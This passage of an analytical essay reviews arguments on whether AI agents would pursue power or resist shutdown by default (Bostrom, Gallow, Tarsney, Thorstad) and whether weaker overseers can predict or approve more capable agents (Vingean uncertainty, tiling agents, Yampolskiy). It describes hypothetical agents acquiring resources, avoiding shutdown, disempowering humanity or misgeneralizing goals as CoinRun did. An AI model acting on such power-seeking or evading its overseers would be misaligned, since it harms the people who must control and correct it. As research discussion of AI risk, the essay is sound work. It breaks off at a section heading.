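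The last bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 100 prizes and she must take one eventually, she has 100 plans, and only one of them takes the first prize. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 99 per cent. The same calculation applied to the courier, for whom three of the four plans begin with staying on. The calculation assumes that Sia can commit to a plan. If she expects to reconsider each day, she also has to predict her own later choices, which complicates the argument.

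Gallow's argument supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. He does not find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Survival often gives an agent more choices, but not always, and it may also leave more to chance. If Sia is new and disruptive, the future may be harder to foresee with her in it. Making herself more intelligent may also leave more to chance, since she does not know what she would choose afterwards.

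### From useful to pursued

Gallow's main complaint about Bostrom's thesis is that it moves too quickly from saying that something would be useful to an agent to saying that the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

Even a small penalty for staying on can change the prediction about the courier. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and staying on reduces the courier's reward by 0.3 whichever place it then chooses. The probability that it stays on falls from 75 per cent to about 45 per cent. An observer who knew all the options but overlooked the penalty would still predict that the courier stays on, and would be wrong more often than right.

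Gallow argues that an observer who knows nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires cannot assume that the downsides of acquiring resources would be negligible for it, even if it could acquire them very easily. A downside is something the agent does not want, he reasons, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. The assumption would still be reasonable for someone who had other evidence about what the agent wanted.

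Thorstad makes a similar point about agents with more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would steal to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad adds that people who fear an AI catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

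Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not close this gap, because an agent with power in their sense is only well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea. He also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and other critics by proving a limited version of the thesis. He models the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He also assumes that all rearrangements of the same utilities are equally likely, that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others. Unlike Gallow,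 he does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If an agent can choose between two situations, and the second lets it do everything the first does and more, it is more likely to choose the second, because the extra option may be useful and the agent can always ignore it. If the second situation expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

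Some of the items that Gallow did not recover fit this pattern. A living agent can usually produce the same result as a dead one by choosing to do nothing. Free information never reduces what an agent can do, because the agent can act as if it had not received it. More money or computing power may raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it tries, though Tarsney admits that this last example is quite idealised. None of these comparisons requires counting end states. If the courier can go to Dreamland tomorrow just as easily as tonight, it loses nothing by staying awake tonight, however many dreams there are.

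Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's comparison requires that an agent can reach exactly the same outcome by either route. Gallow argues that this never happens in real decisions, because the outcomes always differ at least in which choice the agent made, and the agent might care about that difference. It might dislike seeking power, for instance. Tarsney accepts that such an agent might turn down power that would otherwise help it, and that no instrumental goal would then be certain. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake. If so, the two possibilities may balance, and the agent would still be more likely to choose more power.

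Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with random goals will probably choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, an agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the highest expected utility that two different agents could get from each kind of power.

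| Agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out its one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at its one good outcome. To predict which kind of power an agent with an unknown goal will choose, an observer needs to know which kind of agent is more common.

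An agent with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would not face this trade-off, because no other situation could give it a higher expected utility, whatever its goal. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have to deal with others and pursuing power is risky.

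One agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that the group will accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks agents probably have to compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves working out the conditions for this to future work.

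### Possible goals and trained goals

All these results describe agents whose goals are in some sense random, but developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad therefore argues that we learn little about any actual agent by counting possible goals. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and neither is a random process.

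The same applies to the courier. If an observer has good evidence of a 0.95 probability that training gave the highest reward to being off, they should expect the courier to stay on with probability 0.05, however many other end states there are. The CoinRun agents, which ran to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin, learned a goal their designers hadn't intended, but it was closely related to what training had rewarded rather than random.

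Defenders of the theorems accept much of this. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of future AI agents will be anything like random, and that those goals may leave the agents uninterested in power. Turner and colleagues reply only that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That is an empirical claim about training, which the theorems do not establish.

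Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He argues that even an imperfect superintelligence, trained on imperfect data, could reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent might learn that this is the morally better choice without caring about that.

As evidence, Thorstad describes a conversation with GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. This one informal exchange, with a model that Thorstad describes as far from the best, shows that the model can recognise why the plan is wrong, but it cannot show what an agent would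 do if shutdown threatened its task. Thorstad also notes elsewhere in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so.

Experiments on simpler agents show another way training can undermine the prediction. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys for themselves. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut them down so fast in new places that it caused deforestation. An observer who expected these agents to gather resources would have been right, but not for the reason Bostrom gives. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have stopped collecting them once it had enough. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a much wider range of material would make such simple mistakes.

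### When the observer knows the goal

The courier's 3/4 probability of staying on applies only when the observer doesn't know its goal. Suppose the observer learns that the courier's reward is 3 for being off, 2 for the depot, and 1 each for the harbour and the airport. The observer can then predict that the courier will switch itself off. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those rewards would have made it stay on, but that no longer helps the observer predict what it will do.

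Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, invent new technology or make itself more intelligent, because all of these would delay the milk. An agent whose only goal was to destroy itself, and who could do so now, would have no reason to preserve itself.

The details of a goal, such as its deadline, can matter as much as its subject. If an agent wants to know as many digits of pi as possible by this evening, it will probably just keep calculating. If it wants to know as many as possible a thousand years from now, it may do better to spend the first few years building computers. An observer who knows only that it wants digits of pi cannot tell which it will do.

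## Predicting the outcome without predicting the actions

An observer who knows an agent's goal can predict the outcome better than the agent's actions. The observer who did not know about the neighbour's offer wrongly expected the courier to drive, but also expected the parcel to arrive by noon. That second prediction was safer than the observer realised, because the courier changed its plan only to raise the chance of delivery from 0.9 to 0.95.

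### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with an account by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that any writer who imagines a greater intelligence reaches a point where extrapolation breaks down, and that the world will pass beyond our understanding once such intelligences exist.

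The difficulty is mostly with the plot. An author can easily write that a brilliant prisoner escapes, but to describe the escape, the author has to think of a plan that only a brilliant prisoner would think of. Authors can partly make up for this by spending months on a plan that the character makes in seconds, but they still have to find the plan.

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, expected it to win but could not foresee its moves, because anyone who could always predict them could play as well as it did. Arbital holds that we can still know what a mind greater than our own is trying to achieve. It therefore rejects the conclusion, suggested by Vinge's remark, that we can know very little about such minds.

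In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a weak chess player who believes that Kasparov is better than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. But he expects the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to those positions. This prediction is vague because a vast number of positions would satisfy it, but a vast number would also prove it wrong.

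Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He does not need to know where in the city they started. Most predictions in science instead work forward from the present, as when an astronomer uses a planet's current position to predict where it will be. Some problems allow a shortcut past the intermediate steps. If a coin flips over once a minute, anyone can say which face it will show after 100 minutes without imagining each flip, but the same shortcut also gives the face after 37 minutes. Knowing the friend's destination lets Yudkowsky predict where the journey will end, but not the route.

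### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how predicting an outcome without predicting the actions differs from ordinary ignorance. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every move it could make. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue in the same position. If you think there is a 30 per cent chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

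A single move is enough to show why this is consistent. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen. You can't calculate far enough ahead to see whether the sacrifice wins or just loses a queen, but it looks bad, and you think there is a 5 per cent chance that it works. You are sure that Deep Blue can calculate far enough, and that it will sacrifice the queen if and only if that works. So you think there is a 5 per cent chance that Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, and RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time whether it works or not.

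| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices the queen, and it works | 5% | 0.25% |
| Sacrifices the queen, and it fails | 0% | 4.75% |
| Keeps the queen, but the sacrifice would have worked | 0% | 4.75% |
| Keeps the queen, and the sacrifice would have failed | 95% | 90.25% |

In both columns the probability of a sacrifice is 5 per cent, but only Deep Blue's choice depends on whether the sacrifice would work. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, you conclude that the sacrifice works and that you are about to lose. If RandomBlue does so, there is still a 95 per cent chance that it has thrown its queen away. If Deep Blue keeps its queen, you can conclude that the sacrifice would have failed, but you learn nothing about the sacrifice when RandomBlue keeps its queen.

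Real positions have many possible moves, and Deep Blue chooses the one it estimates is most likely to win. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue and think one move is clearly its best, but it plays another. Your favourite may have been worse than you thought, but the move it played also had to beat all the others, so that move was probably much better than you thought. A surprising move from Deep Blue is therefore evidence that your chances are worse than you thought.

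You should be able to beat RandomBlue easily, even though it uses your own forecasts. You always play the best move you can see, and RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time. Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that look disastrous. In a game of 40 moves, the probability that RandomBlue plays at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. If your forecasts are accurate on average, Deep Blue will also play about two such moves per game, but it will choose them because its search rated them highly.

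The two players differ only because you cannot calculate everything. The rules of chess and the position on the board already determine whether the sacrifice works, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power (what philosophers call a logically omniscient reasoner) would know the answer. If that reasoner also knew Deep Blue's program, they would predict each of its moves with certainty, and a RandomBlue built from those predictions would play exactly like Deep Blue. For anyone else, the probabilities of the separate moves leave out part of what they believe about the game.

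A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. In Arbital's example, someone who knows only the rules of chess can give each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, which guarantees calibration. A RandomBlue built from those forecasts would move at random, but its creator could still correctly predict that the real Deep Blue would win.

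Being hard to predict is not a sign of skill. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) points out that Kasparov would have more trouble predicting a weak player's moves than the weak player would have predicting his. Kasparov knows that his opponent will eventually leave a piece undefended, but he can't know when. Both players expect Kasparov to win, even though neither can fully predict the other's moves.

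### Thermostats and pinballs

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that predicting an outcome without predicting the actions has much to do with intelligence. One compared the drive to the airport with a pinball machine. Nobody can calculate how the ball will bounce off the bumpers, but everyone knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent.

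Another reader replied that the two predictions work differently. Someone who knew how likely the ball was to go left or right at every bumper could work out from those probabilities alone that it would reach the bottom. With Kasparov, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win, because the probabilities of his moves are not enough, as RandomBlue shows.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Optimization*, an article he last edited in May 2026, by comparing a ball rolling down a complicated mountain with the chess program Stockfish. To predict where the ball will stop, an observer should follow the slope from point to point until the ball gets stuck in a pit, and should not assume that it will steer around pits to reach the bottom. But the best way for a person to understand Stockfish's moves is to ask how they will later lead to a win.

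One reader observed that if he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat varies its actions to keep the temperature the same, much as the friend would take another road if the first was closed. The reader concluded that it isn't mysterious to know a result without knowing the actions that lead to it, because this kind of agent or device selects its actions to produce the result.

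He is right that such predictions do not require intelligence. But an action can be unpredictable for more than one reason. The owner of the thermostat does not know tomorrow's weather, and the passenger does not know the roads. With a weather report or a street map, they could predict the actions much better, because they already understand how a thermostat works or how a driver picks a route. A weak player facing Deep Blue can see the whole board and knows the rules, but still can't predict its move. Vingean uncertainty refers to this last case, in which the observer has the relevant facts but lacks the skill to predict the action from them.

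### Knowing which way the agent is steering

To be confident of reaching the airport, the passenger has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. If any of these beliefs is wrong, he may miss his flight.

Knowing which side Kasparov is playing is the chess equivalent of knowing the friend's destination. Yudkowsky notes that someone who does not know this can't say whether White or Black will win. They can still predict that the game will probably not be a draw.

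An observer may recognise great skill without knowing what it is for. In an example from Arbital, explorers find a giant alien machine. They can guess that its metal pipes are hard so they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently. They can tell from this that the builders were extremely intelligent. But they can't predict what the machine will produce, because they don't know what the electricity is for.

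An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can sometimes infer it from what the agent has done. Arbital suggests that if a short description fits the results of all the agent's actions so far, the observer might treat that result as the agent's goal and expect it again, without being able to predict any particular action. This would work for a courier who has delivered forty parcels by forty different routes. It would have failed for the CoinRun agent, which ignored the coin once the researchers moved it.

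### Strength compared with the opposition

Even when the observer knows the goal, the agent has to be strong enough to reach it. Yudkowsky describes a goal as an ordering of outcomes, such as

A < B ~ C < D ~ E

where < means "is worse than" and ~ means "is as good as". The more capable an observer thinks the agent is, the more probability they should give to the outcomes on the right. If a powerful enemy opposes the agent, the observer may expect an outcome near the left of the ordering, but a capable agent should still lose less badly than an incapable one would.

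In chess, past results are a good guide to strength. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He could not have predicted the moves of a program not yet written, but he judged correctly how strong such programs would be. In 1978 he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5, although he lost a game. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was closer, at 3.5 to 2.5, so a prediction that it would win the match would have been right even though it did not win every game.

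Yudkowsky also proposes a general measure of how hard a result was to reach. If an unguided process would do at least as well, by the agent's own standards, with probability *p*, the agent's optimisation power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. *Optimization* gives the example of a result that only one random attempt in a million would match, which works out at 19.9 bits. If a driver turning at random would reach the customer by noon one time in a thousand, a courier who arrives by noon has shown about 10 bits of optimisation power.

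One commenter on *Aiming at the Target* objects that this mixes up intelligence and power, because an agent can also reach more of its goals by being rich or well connected. Another replies that intelligence is how clever the agent's program is and power is what resources it has, and that a stupid agent with powerful technology will beat a clever one without it. Mixing the two does no harm when the aim is to predict an outcome. A parcel arrives just as surely whether the courier has a fast van or knows a short cut. But a courier who has always relied on the van may fail if it breaks down.

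When an agent is much more capable than you, you may only be able to predict the minimum it will achieve. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake that you can predict. If you can find a plan that would succeed nine times out of ten, an efficient agent with the same goal should do at least as well, whether or not it uses your plan. Its best plan may be far better than yours, and you may have no way of knowing how much better. Arbital compares this to people in the tenth century using their own understanding of the world to try to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology.

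Anyone can work out the best possible play in a very simple game. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always force a draw, so even a superintelligence could not beat that player by legal moves. Its moves would not surprise us either, because people already know what perfect play looks like. Arbital adds that this no longer holds if we count everything that might happen in the room, since a superintelligence could distract or bribe its opponent.

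### Strength in the situation at hand

An agent that is strong in general may be weak in the particular situation where someone is relying on it. The simplest case is a change of domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* contrasts what a modern chess program could do on the board, which a novice cannot imagine, with what it could do in the rest of the world. The novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. So the prediction that the program will win assumes that the game stays on the board, and it fails if someone unplugs the computer.

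Strength can also vary within a single kind of game. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. After AlphaGo won the second game, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, discussed how its games could look evenly matched to human players and still end in a win for the machine. On that view, a close-looking game is no reason to doubt that the stronger player will win. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated his essay and that it might be years before anyone knew what truly superhuman Go looked like.

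AlphaGo lost the fourth game but won the other four, so the prediction that it would win the match was still correct. The loss shows a weakness in how observers make such predictions. An observer who can't follow the moves has to judge the agent by its results, which cover only the positions that have arisen so far. This observer will take a strange move for a brilliant one, as with Deep Blue's queen sacrifice. If the move is in fact a blunder, the observer will become more confident just as the program's chances of winning fall.

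The risk is greater when the opponent looks for the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a program plays superbly except in one unusual kind of position, which comes up in one ordinary game in a thousand. Based on its record, an observer might give it a 99.9 per cent chance of winning the next game. But an opponent who knows about the weakness and can bring about that kind of position in half of their games will win about half of them, even without being the better player overall. To predict the result, the observer would have to know how the program does against opponents who look for its worst positions, and its record against ordinary opponents doesn't include that information.

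### Side effects

An outcome prediction covers only the differences that the agent's goal ranks. If nothing opposes an agent with the ordering above, an observer can expect D or E, but the ordering gives no reason to expect one over the other. This doesn't matter if D and E are two ways of checkmating the same king. But suppose the parcel arrives by noon in both, and in E the courier has also driven across the customer's flower beds. The courier's utility function scores both outcomes 1.

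The courier may have a reason to drive over the flower beds, so whether it does isn't necessarily a matter of chance. If driving round them gives it a 0.900 chance of arriving on time and driving over them gives it 0.901, it will drive over them. Because its goal gives no weight to flowers, it will destroy any number of them for even the smallest gain in reliability. The side effects therefore depend on which means the agent finds best, and an observer can't predict which means a more capable agent will choose.

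The same is true of instrumental goals. Bostrom holds that their pursuit is predictable but the specific actions are not. An observer may correctly predict that a superintelligent agent will acquire energy, but the agent could do so in ways that would not occur to us, perhaps even by using undiscovered physical phenomena. Without knowing how the agent will get its energy, the observer can't predict what will happen to anything in its way.

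An agent with a modest goal can still have large side effects. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specifications. Each test is worth less to it than the one before, but if it has nothing better to do and using more resources has no downside, it will go on testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Someone could correctly predict that there would soon be 32 paperclips without predicting any of this later activity.

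Likewise, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent that cared only about one small region of space, such as its home planet, could still have reason to collect resources from far beyond it. The agent could use them to find better ways of running that region or to build stronger defences around it. An observer who looked only at what the goal was about would expect the agent to stay in that region.

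The side effects can also change suddenly while the predicted outcome stays the same. Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, and it currently gets the most by cooperating with people. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would instantly become sinister if its situation changed so that it expected to get more decimals by destroying the human species. The prediction that it would calculate more decimals of pi would be correct both before and after the change.

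### Approving a successor

The same limits apply to anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A designer therefore has to decide whether to switch on a new system without knowing exactly what it will see, think or do. An AI system that designs its own successor, or changes its own code, is in the same position.

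Arbital puts the requirement in terms of logic. The successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every" and "there is". Suppose a dispatcher is considering a new courier program. The dispatcher can't check a list of the routes it will take, because nobody can make the list. But the dispatcher may be able to establish the following:

For every route *r*, if the program takes *r*, then *r* has at least a 0.9 chance of delivering the parcel on time.

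The dispatcher can believe this without knowing any value of *r*, because the evidence comes from how the program chooses. If the program accurately estimates each route's chance of success and rejects every route below 0.9, the statement follows. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned in roughly this way. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, which gave them good grounds for believing that it was trying to win and going about it effectively.

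Arbital calls this kind of thinking Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about a thinking system, especially one similar to yourself, when you can't predict exactly what it will conclude. People may do this often. For example, when you decide to think about a problem for another minute, you expect your answer to improve, but you can't know what the new answer will be, or you would have it already. An agent is reflectively stable if it thinks the way it would want itself to think, and so sees no reason to rewrite its own reasoning.

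The main attempt to make this precise is the theory of tiling agents, which are agents that can approve successors of the same kind as themselves, which can approve similar successors in turn. The simplest version uses proofs. Suppose a courier program takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering replacing itself with a faster program that uses the same axioms and rule. The courier can infer that the new program will take only actions it has proved safe. To approve the replacement, the courier needs only the further premise that anything these axioms prove safe is in fact safe. This premise seems trivial to add, since the courier already relies on the axioms for its own actions.

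A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out. For any standard set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, if the axioms can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", they can also prove the statement itself. So if the courier could prove, for every action, that a proof of safety means the action is safe, it could also prove that every action is safe, including driving off a bridge. A courier with reliable axioms therefore can't approve its successor by this argument.

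The courier could approve a successor with weaker axioms, as long as its own axioms were strong enough to show that the weaker ones never prove anything false. But that successor could approve only a program with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. A designer wants a more capable successor to be able to prove more.

Work on tiling agents has formalized the requirement that a designer trust a successor without knowing its actions. It has also shown that an agent that trusts its own reasoning does not automatically trust the same reasoning in a copy of itself. According to Arbital, research on a formal account of Vingean reflection is only slowly getting started. The proof-based version also leaves out most real agents, which act on beliefs that are only probable. To rely on the new courier program, a dispatcher has to know that its estimates are accurate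 on roads it has never driven, and no proof about how it chooses between routes can establish that.

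## Can a weaker predictor foresee a stronger agent's actions?

A dispatcher may be able to approve a new courier program without listing the routes it will take. If Yampolskiy's proof is correct, a dispatcher less intelligent than the program could not list those routes accurately, no matter how well they knew its goal.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction, so he starts by supposing the opposite of what he wants to prove:

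1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. The person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Someone who can predict a chess player's moves can also play them, but only if they work out each move before their own clock runs out. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), the strongest current chess program, Stockfish 18, evaluates millions of positions per second. Someone with its code could in principle find the same move by doing the calculations by hand, but not before the game was over. At one position a minute, a million positions would take almost two years without a break.

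A person could predict a chess program's move in time by running a copy on another computer, as long as the copy had the same settings and the program did not use random numbers. Running the copy would not make the person any better at chess. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* notes that a program's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest but not the chess ideas behind the choice.

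Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as strong as the original program, so nothing weaker has predicted it. That is reasonable, but it restricts the proof to people who predict without such help. In practice, a copy also shows only what the agent would do in situations that someone can reproduce, and a dispatcher can't reproduce tomorrow's traffic. If the agent can spend money or send messages, the dispatcher also has to stop the copy from doing so.

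A person who makes the same decisions as an agent in one domain is not necessarily as smart as the agent, because the person may not match it in other domains. In noughts and crosses, a careful person could predict a superintelligence's moves, except when it chooses between equally good squares, and still be far less intelligent. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can check the source code of a program that only plays noughts and crosses and does not learn, and that such a program is fully explainable. His argument therefore shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions in all domains.

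Yampolskiy's argument also rules out only complete accuracy. A person who can't predict every decision could still be right 999 times out of 1,000, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can conclude from an AI system's past behaviour about its decisions in a new environment. The system's decision is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Yampolskiy's proof is about strong predictability. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous options. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a courier program will never drive across a playground may not need to know which street it will take.

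### How accurate a weaker predictor can be

Yampolskiy's argument still contains a sound idea, that someone who predicts a strong player well can also play well. We can calculate how closely the two are linked. Suppose that at each turn a person predicts what a strong chess program would do and then plays that move, and that the prediction is right with probability *p*. A correct prediction costs the person nothing. A wrong one costs at most *L*, where the cost of a move is how much it would lower the chance of winning if the program took over for the rest of the game. The person then loses, on average, at most

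(1 − *p*) × *L*

per move compared with the program. If *p* is 0.95 and no mistake costs more than 20 percentage points, the average loss is at most one percentage point per move. This can still add up to 40 points over forty moves. (Strictly, *p* has to be the person's accuracy in the positions that their own moves lead to, which may differ from those the program would have reached.)

The same formula limits how accurate a weaker player can be. Suppose that whatever method the person uses, they lose at least *D* per move on average compared with the program. Copying their own predictions is one such method, so (1 − *p*) × *L* must be at least *D*, and therefore

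*p* ≤ 1 − *D*/*L*

If *D* is one percentage point and *L* is 20, the person can predict at most 95 per cent of the program's moves. If a single mistake can lose the whole game, *L* is 100 and the limit rises to 99 per cent. Whenever *D* is greater than zero, *p* must be less than 1, which is Yampolskiy's conclusion. But a person only slightly weaker than the program may be able to predict nearly all of its moves.

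An observer can be bad at predicting an agent's actions and still be as good as the agent at its task. Suppose a courier picks at random among ten equally good times to leave the depot. An observer will guess the time correctly only a tenth of the time, but a courier who left at the times the observer guessed would deliver just as many parcels.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that an observer's surprise at an agent's actions is proportional to the difference in their intelligence. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample, because a good player's moves cause little surprise however large the difference is. The rule does support the weaker claim that some wrong predictions matter to the result. If someone plays the moves they predict a program would make, and still plays worse than the program, some of the moves they predicted wrongly must have been worse than the program's. A person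 who predicts 95 per cent of the program's moves may therefore miss the ones that decide the game.

It is also much harder to predict a whole plan than a single step. If the moves are independent, someone who predicts each one with 95 per cent accuracy has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, chance of predicting forty in a row. In practice, mistakes may cluster in a few difficult games, which would raise the share of games predicted from start to finish above 13 per cent. With independent moves, an even chance of predicting all forty would require about 98.3 per cent accuracy. Someone who only has to predict the next move can also correct for each mistake by looking at the board, but someone who has to approve a forty-step plan before it starts can't.

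### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from computer science. One is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs show a behaviour, such as producing a specific output, and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will show that behaviour.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why results like this do not make ordinary software unpredictable. A calculator program could run another program in the background and start giving wrong answers if that program ever stops. To know whether the calculator will always work, we would have to know whether the other program stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program (the halting problem). So no general method can decide whether a program is a reliable calculator.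 But engineers still build reliable calculators, because they can avoid writing programs like this one.

The essay uses this example against a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who imagined an AI system that runs an arbitrary program and starts hurting people if the program stops. No general method could identify every such system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a more limited method could still work for many actual systems. But because a highly intelligent system could probably run any program, they think developers who claim that such a system is safe must explain why its behaviour does not depend on programs that nobody can analyse.

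Rice's theorem applies to stupid programs as well as clever ones, and even a superintelligent checker could not get round it. It therefore gives no reason to think that a weak predictor is worse off than a strong one. It also does not rule out predicting a decision that has a deadline. If a chess program has three minutes to move, running a copy for three minutes will show which move it makes.

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. The idea applies to unintelligent programs too. Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change colour according to simple rules about their neighbours. If an agent is irreducible, an observer can't work out its next action without running it, but could still find out early by running a copy on a faster computer.

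Irreducibility may also apply only to the details. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if the observer ignores small-scale details. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones. Similarly, it might be possible to predict the kind of action an agent will take, or the outcome, even if its exact actions are irreducible.

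Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer their own argument, which does concern intelligence. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the decision through. Suppose a simple procedure could predict whether a certain agent would cause harm. If the agent were intelligent enough, it could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its thinking without doing the thinking. This contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. They accept that an outsider might in principle predict someone's choice of dinner from detailed knowledge of their brain, but this would take far more calculation than the choice itself.

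Their assumption is plausible for choices between similar options. Someone deciding between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will choose until they think about it, but they can be sure beforehand that they won't poison the other guests. If an agent's decision not to harm people is equally one-sided, both the agent and an observer might be able to predict it without repeating all of the agent's reasoning.

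### How complex a predictor has to be

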